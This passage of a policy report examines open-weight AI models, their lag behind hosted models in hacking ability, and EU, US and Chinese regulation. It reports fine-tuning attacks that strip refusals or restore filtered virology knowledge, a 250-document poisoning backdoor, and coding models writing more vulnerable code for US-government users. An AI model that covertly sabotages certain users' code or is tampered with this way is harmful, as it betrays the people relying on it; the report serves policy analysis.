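| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

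These figures don't show whether the gap narrowed or widened during 2026, because they were calculated with different methods. They are also averages, while progress comes in jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April had shown some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had seen.

### What a lag of months buys

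AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. When a hosted model gains a new hacking ability, defenders with access to it can look for the flaws it is able to exploit and repair them before anyone can download a model that does the same. They are ready in time only if

t(find) + t(fix) + t(install) < L

where L is the lag. Suppose that it takes two months to find the flaws, one month to write the repairs and four months for most organisations to install them. Seven months is longer than most of the estimates for hacking, so many of the slowest organisations would still be exposed when the open-weight model arrived.

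The lag helps most if defenders get the strongest hosted models early, which is the purpose of programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak. It is less help to a hospital or small company that is outside these programmes and has to wait for its suppliers to send updates.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. In such cases, users are exposed from when a fix is published until they install it. An open-weight model's lag of months behind the frontier does not protect them if the model can already turn the fix into an exploit.

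Once an ability reaches open-weight models, it may be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in the attack, but on short tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who can retry dozens of times for the same money can tolerate a less reliable model.

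Preparation is different in biology because software updates can't protect people from a virus. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company might be able to change its screening software in a few months, but governments would probably need longer to make every supplier use it.

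## What governments require and what the policy dispute is about

As of December 2026, developers can legally publish the weights of capable models in the European Union, the United States and China, but all three governments are adding or considering conditions. The EU has binding rules and began enforcing them with fines in August. The US relies on a voluntary federal review and a few state laws while Congress considers stricter bills. China has proposed new export controls.

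### The EU's exemption for open models

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts open-source developers from both kinds of documentation if they let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

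Some open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits it to licences without monetisation, and some developers write their own licences, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

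C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and T is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes out at about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cross it after about 16 trillion tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* come out at about 2.3 × 10²², too small even for the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model.

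The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold, and can argue that its model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model poses systemic risk has to run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. Foreign companies have the same duties if people in the EU can download their models. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

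People who modify a model have few duties. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then has to document only the changes. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on a filtered model used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. Someone could therefore restore the filtered-out virology knowledge by fine-tuning and publish the result without taking on any of a provider's duties under this Act.

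### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has no separate rules for open weights, but signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they will distribute the model. Refusal training that a free tool can undo in minutes should not meet that standard in an open-weight release.

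Data filtering is the first example in the Code's list of possible safeguards. The Code describes filtering out data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. This is closer to filtering for behaviour than to removing weapons knowledge, where filtering has worked better. The list also includes withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually.

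Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as necessary if a risk becomes unacceptable. Developers cannot do this with an open-weight model after release, so controlling its risks depends almost entirely on the assessment beforehand. The Code calls for a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing later, but lets the developer decide its size.

The Code also uses the moving baseline that OpenAI's researchers warned about. A signatory does not have to protect a model against theft if a more capable model has public weights. Each strong open-weight release therefore removes this requirement for signatories' weaker models.

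### US federal policy and state laws

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the US government not to restrict published weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence about the risks and preparing to act if they grew.

The Biden administration controlled exports of some models. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

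According to the trade publication PPC Land, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 reviving a safety review of new models before release, which he had abolished 17 months earlier. The review is officially voluntary. Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. If they are exempt, the review leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most.

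The government has used stronger powers against hosted models. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on July 1 with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

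California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI safety. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a June draft in Congress that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models.

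### Bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

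A narrower bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The last column of the table is inferred from these descriptions, since the effect on open weights will depend on the final wording.

| Bill | Main requirement or power | Likely effect on open weights |
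|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Evaluations; power to block dangerous models | The government could stop a release but not undo one |
| MONITOR | Approval before release | Approval would be final, because nobody could revoke it for copies |
| SAFE AI | Evaluators inside companies; liability | A developer might be liable for copies it can't monitor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A way to shut systems down | Developers could not comply for downloaded copies |

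Of these, MONITOR fits open weights best, because it applies at the last point when the developer still has control. The kill-switch bill would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covers, unless Congress exempted them. A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

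### China's proposed export controls

In July 2026, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.AI, the developer of GLM) about limiting the export of model weights and training data (Trivium China, *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*). The ministry proposed new export controls in October. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, not a decision to do so. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later, which supports that reading.

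China has also come closer than the EU to recommending the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from September 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. The framework has since reached version 3.0.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

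The launch of Kimi K3 started the public dispute in the US. Soon afterward, Axios reported that officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models, for example by letting American companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials had blocked these ideas for fear of stifling innovation.

On July 24, 77 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but signed over the weekend, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic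 CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against the large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

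The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. Both oppose a blanket ban, want legal action against improper copying, and accept that nobody can withdraw published weights. They disagree mainly about whether openness makes people safer.

### Does openness help defenders?

The signatories argue that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers', and that a broad community can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei doubts both claims. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

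Both defenders and attackers have used open models in computer security, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 and hackers did with a DeepSeek model. Nobody has counted how many attacks open models prevented and how many they enabled. The comparison should also account for what defenders would have had without open models, which for a vetted security company is a stronger hosted model. The software developer antirez objects that volunteers who maintain open-source software are often outside the vetting programmes. Researchers could test how much access helps defenders by giving some software projects early access to a strong model and comparing how fast they and other projects fix flaws.

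Amodei's point about biology is stronger on defence than on attack. Vaccines take a long time to make and distribute regardless of what attackers can do, but no one has measured how much a model helps someone produce a working pathogen. The study of novices using models covered only computer tasks. Amodei wants testing to settle the question, but a safe test can use only stand-ins for the dangerous work, so it may leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

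Research on safeguards partly supports the letter. Access to models' weights allowed Qi, Tamirisa, Hossain and their colleagues to study how refusals fail. So far, though, open weights have helped researchers much more in showing that safeguards break than in building one that lasts.

### Concentration of power

The signatories call a small number of closed models "single points of failure". The June letter to Anthropic is good evidence for this, because one unpublished order cut off customers around the world from two leading models, one of them for almost three weeks. The order would not have affected anyone running a downloaded model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that such decisions can build up into a policy without the public consultation that a formal rule requires.

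However, users of open weights also depend on a few suppliers. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Beijing can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, but it could block the release of new versions, and a model without updates loses value quickly. A company that moves to open weights to escape Washington's control over hosted models may need Beijing's permission for upgrades.

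Amodei's main worry about power is that an authoritarian government could build the strongest models and use them for military superiority or repression. He says this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, so it is an argument for chip controls, not for limits on open models. Antirez sees more danger in a few chief executives making decisions for everybody without a public mandate.

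### Published weights and leaked ones

Antirez accepts that AI could be very dangerous but thinks open models are the mildest of its risks. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and one person with access could leak it. The leaked model would probably be stronger than any open one, and its developer would not have prepared it for release. Let q be the chance of such a leak, H(closed) the harm it would do and H(open) the harm from publishing a weaker model. Antirez's ranking then holds if

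H(open) < q × H(closed)

If the leaked model would do five times as much harm, q would have to exceed 20%. Outsiders can't estimate q with any confidence. The two risks also add up, since publishing one model doesn't prevent the theft of another.

Antirez's ranking also assumes that developers test open models before release, and that similarly capable hosted models have been available for some time. Leading open models do usually trail hosted ones by several months. But most of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis reviewed had no published safety results.

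Like Amodei, antirez thinks developers could make open models safer, in his case by removing whole branches of science from the training data. He thinks a model without that background can't make up for it with the limited text that fits in a prompt. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* is evidence against this for short questions, but nobody has tested it for a long project that draws on hundreds of papers.

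### Commercial interests

David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said that protection had never been the goal. An unnamed source told Axios that every few months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. This fits Sacks's accusation, but the source did not name the labs.

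The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft, which organised the letter, rents out servers that host them. Many signatories also benefit from the letter's defence of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Mandatory testing would probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a smaller rival, because Anthropic already employs people to test its models. Amodei supports exempting less capable models made by startups and universities, which would remove much of that advantage. These interests are a reason to ask both sides for evidence, but they don't show which side is right about attackers and defenders.

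### What testing before release could do

Testing before release is feasible. British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power to delay the release.

A test also has to cover what users can do to a model after its release, as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did in part. Even a thorough test gives little evidence about attack methods that people invent later. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter conditions as models become more capable, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

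The hardest problem is that attackers can choose which model to use. If nine developers withhold a dangerous ability and a tenth publishes a model that has it, attackers will use that model. Testing in one country therefore helps only when that country's developers would otherwise have published the most dangerous model. Most of the capable open-weight models are currently Chinese, so a Chinese testing requirement would achieve more than an American one. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

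The US could forbid American sites and cloud companies from distributing an untested foreign model. That would keep it out of most legitimate businesses, but people could still download it elsewhere.

### What export controls could do

Export controls normally stop a particular item from reaching a particular recipient. A published file has no particular recipient, so the controls have to apply earlier. Khawam argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

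One such point is the supply of chips for training. The Commerce Department's rule of November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, fewer than the 1,024 that the Allen Institute had for Olmo 3. The rule also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by renting computing power in several places.

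Chip controls could slow the development of the next strong open model in China, but they don't affect models that are already public. They also hardly hinder tampering, which takes so little computing that an attacker can rent the chips almost anywhere.

Governments can also intervene when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. They can order companies under their jurisdiction to keep weights private, as China's proposal might allow. This would work for future models, but it would give up the benefits of openness along with the risks unless officials distinguished safe releases from dangerous ones, which again requires testing.

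Another purpose of banning foreign models at home would be to protect their users. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. It also cites a Booz Allen test in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Both findings are good reasons for a water company or government agency to be careful about what it installs, although there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. A domestic ban would not stop an attacker abroad, however.

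### An antitrust exemption in return for open releases

American labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any lab using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Open releases are now voluntary and irregular, and a schedule could let businesses plan around American models.

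The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. If capability and danger rise together, that is possible only while

c(rival) < c(release) < c(danger)

where c(rival) is the capability of the best available alternative and c(danger) is the level at which publishing becomes unacceptable. The Manhattan Institute believes that this range exists but is narrow. Each stronger Chinese release narrows it further, and once c(rival) passes c(danger), no American model can meet both conditions. Filtering could widen the range by separating usefulness from danger, which looks more promising for virology than for hacking.

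The proposal would mainly change whose open models people use. It would reduce misuse only if its evaluations led to safer models and other developers then copied the methods used to make them. It would also pressure evaluators to pass models, because a failed evaluation would disrupt the schedule that the deal depends on.

### Public money for safer open models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, and Hedlin thinks the total should be tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would also favour secure American open models when buying, and closed labs could sell other American companies the right to train on their models' outputs.

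Hedlin argues that the US could then share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Strong American open models would also make US proposals for joint rules more credible, since the rules would bind both countries.

Subsidies can't remove dangerous models from the internet, and attackers have no reason to prefer a safer one. But subsidies could pay for safeguards that companies have little incentive to develop, and for the missing experiment on filtering at a larger scale. The 2.1 million chip-hours for a second version of a model like gpt-oss-120b would cost roughly $4 million to $8 million, a tiny part of Hedlin's budget. Governments would learn from the experiment whether filtering is worth requiring.

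### Could a law require data filtering?

Governments already regulate training data for other purposes. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, providers of public chatbot services must filter illegal content from their training data. They must check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and 96% must pass. A filtering rule is therefore possible, but this check was designed for fairly common content.

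Dangerous biology is much rarer. If a share s of the remaining documents is dangerous, the chance that an inspector finds at least one in a random sample of n is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In the earlier example, a filter left 50 dangerous documents among about 979,000. A sample of 4,000 would have only an 18% chance of including at least one. The inspector would have to read about 59,000 documents to raise that chance to 95%. Using a classifier to choose which ones to read would save work, but a classifier like the developer's would tend to miss the same dangerous documents.

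A law about the filtering process would also have to define dangerous text in detail, and regulators would have to keep that definition confidential. They would still have to trust that the developer trained the model on the data it showed them.

Regulators could instead set a standard for the finished model, requiring it to score near chance on confidential questions both as released and after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. This would include fine-tuning on harmless text to reveal suppressed knowledge. Regulators would need only the weights to test the model, and the developer could choose how to meet the standard. The EU's Code moves toward such a standard by calling for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, but it doesn't specify the number of fine-tuning steps or a passing score.

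No known model withstands fine-tuning combined with supplied documents, so a rule requiring models to do so would ban the publication of capable models. A realistic rule would require models to withstand attacks up to a specified, limited size, and would cover a narrow subject, such as the most dangerous parts of virology. A strict standard for hacking might force developers to remove much of the coding ability that people want.

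EU officials already have a way to ask about filters. Signatories to the Code must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a safety report before putting a systemic-risk model on the market. They must also keep a detailed description of their safeguards for at least ten years and provide it on request. The Office could use these documents to compare filters across companies and learn which ones work when tested. For smaller models that qualify for the open-source exemption, it can normally expect only the copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The Commission can fine a developer that misreports its filter, but the unfiltered weights will already be public.
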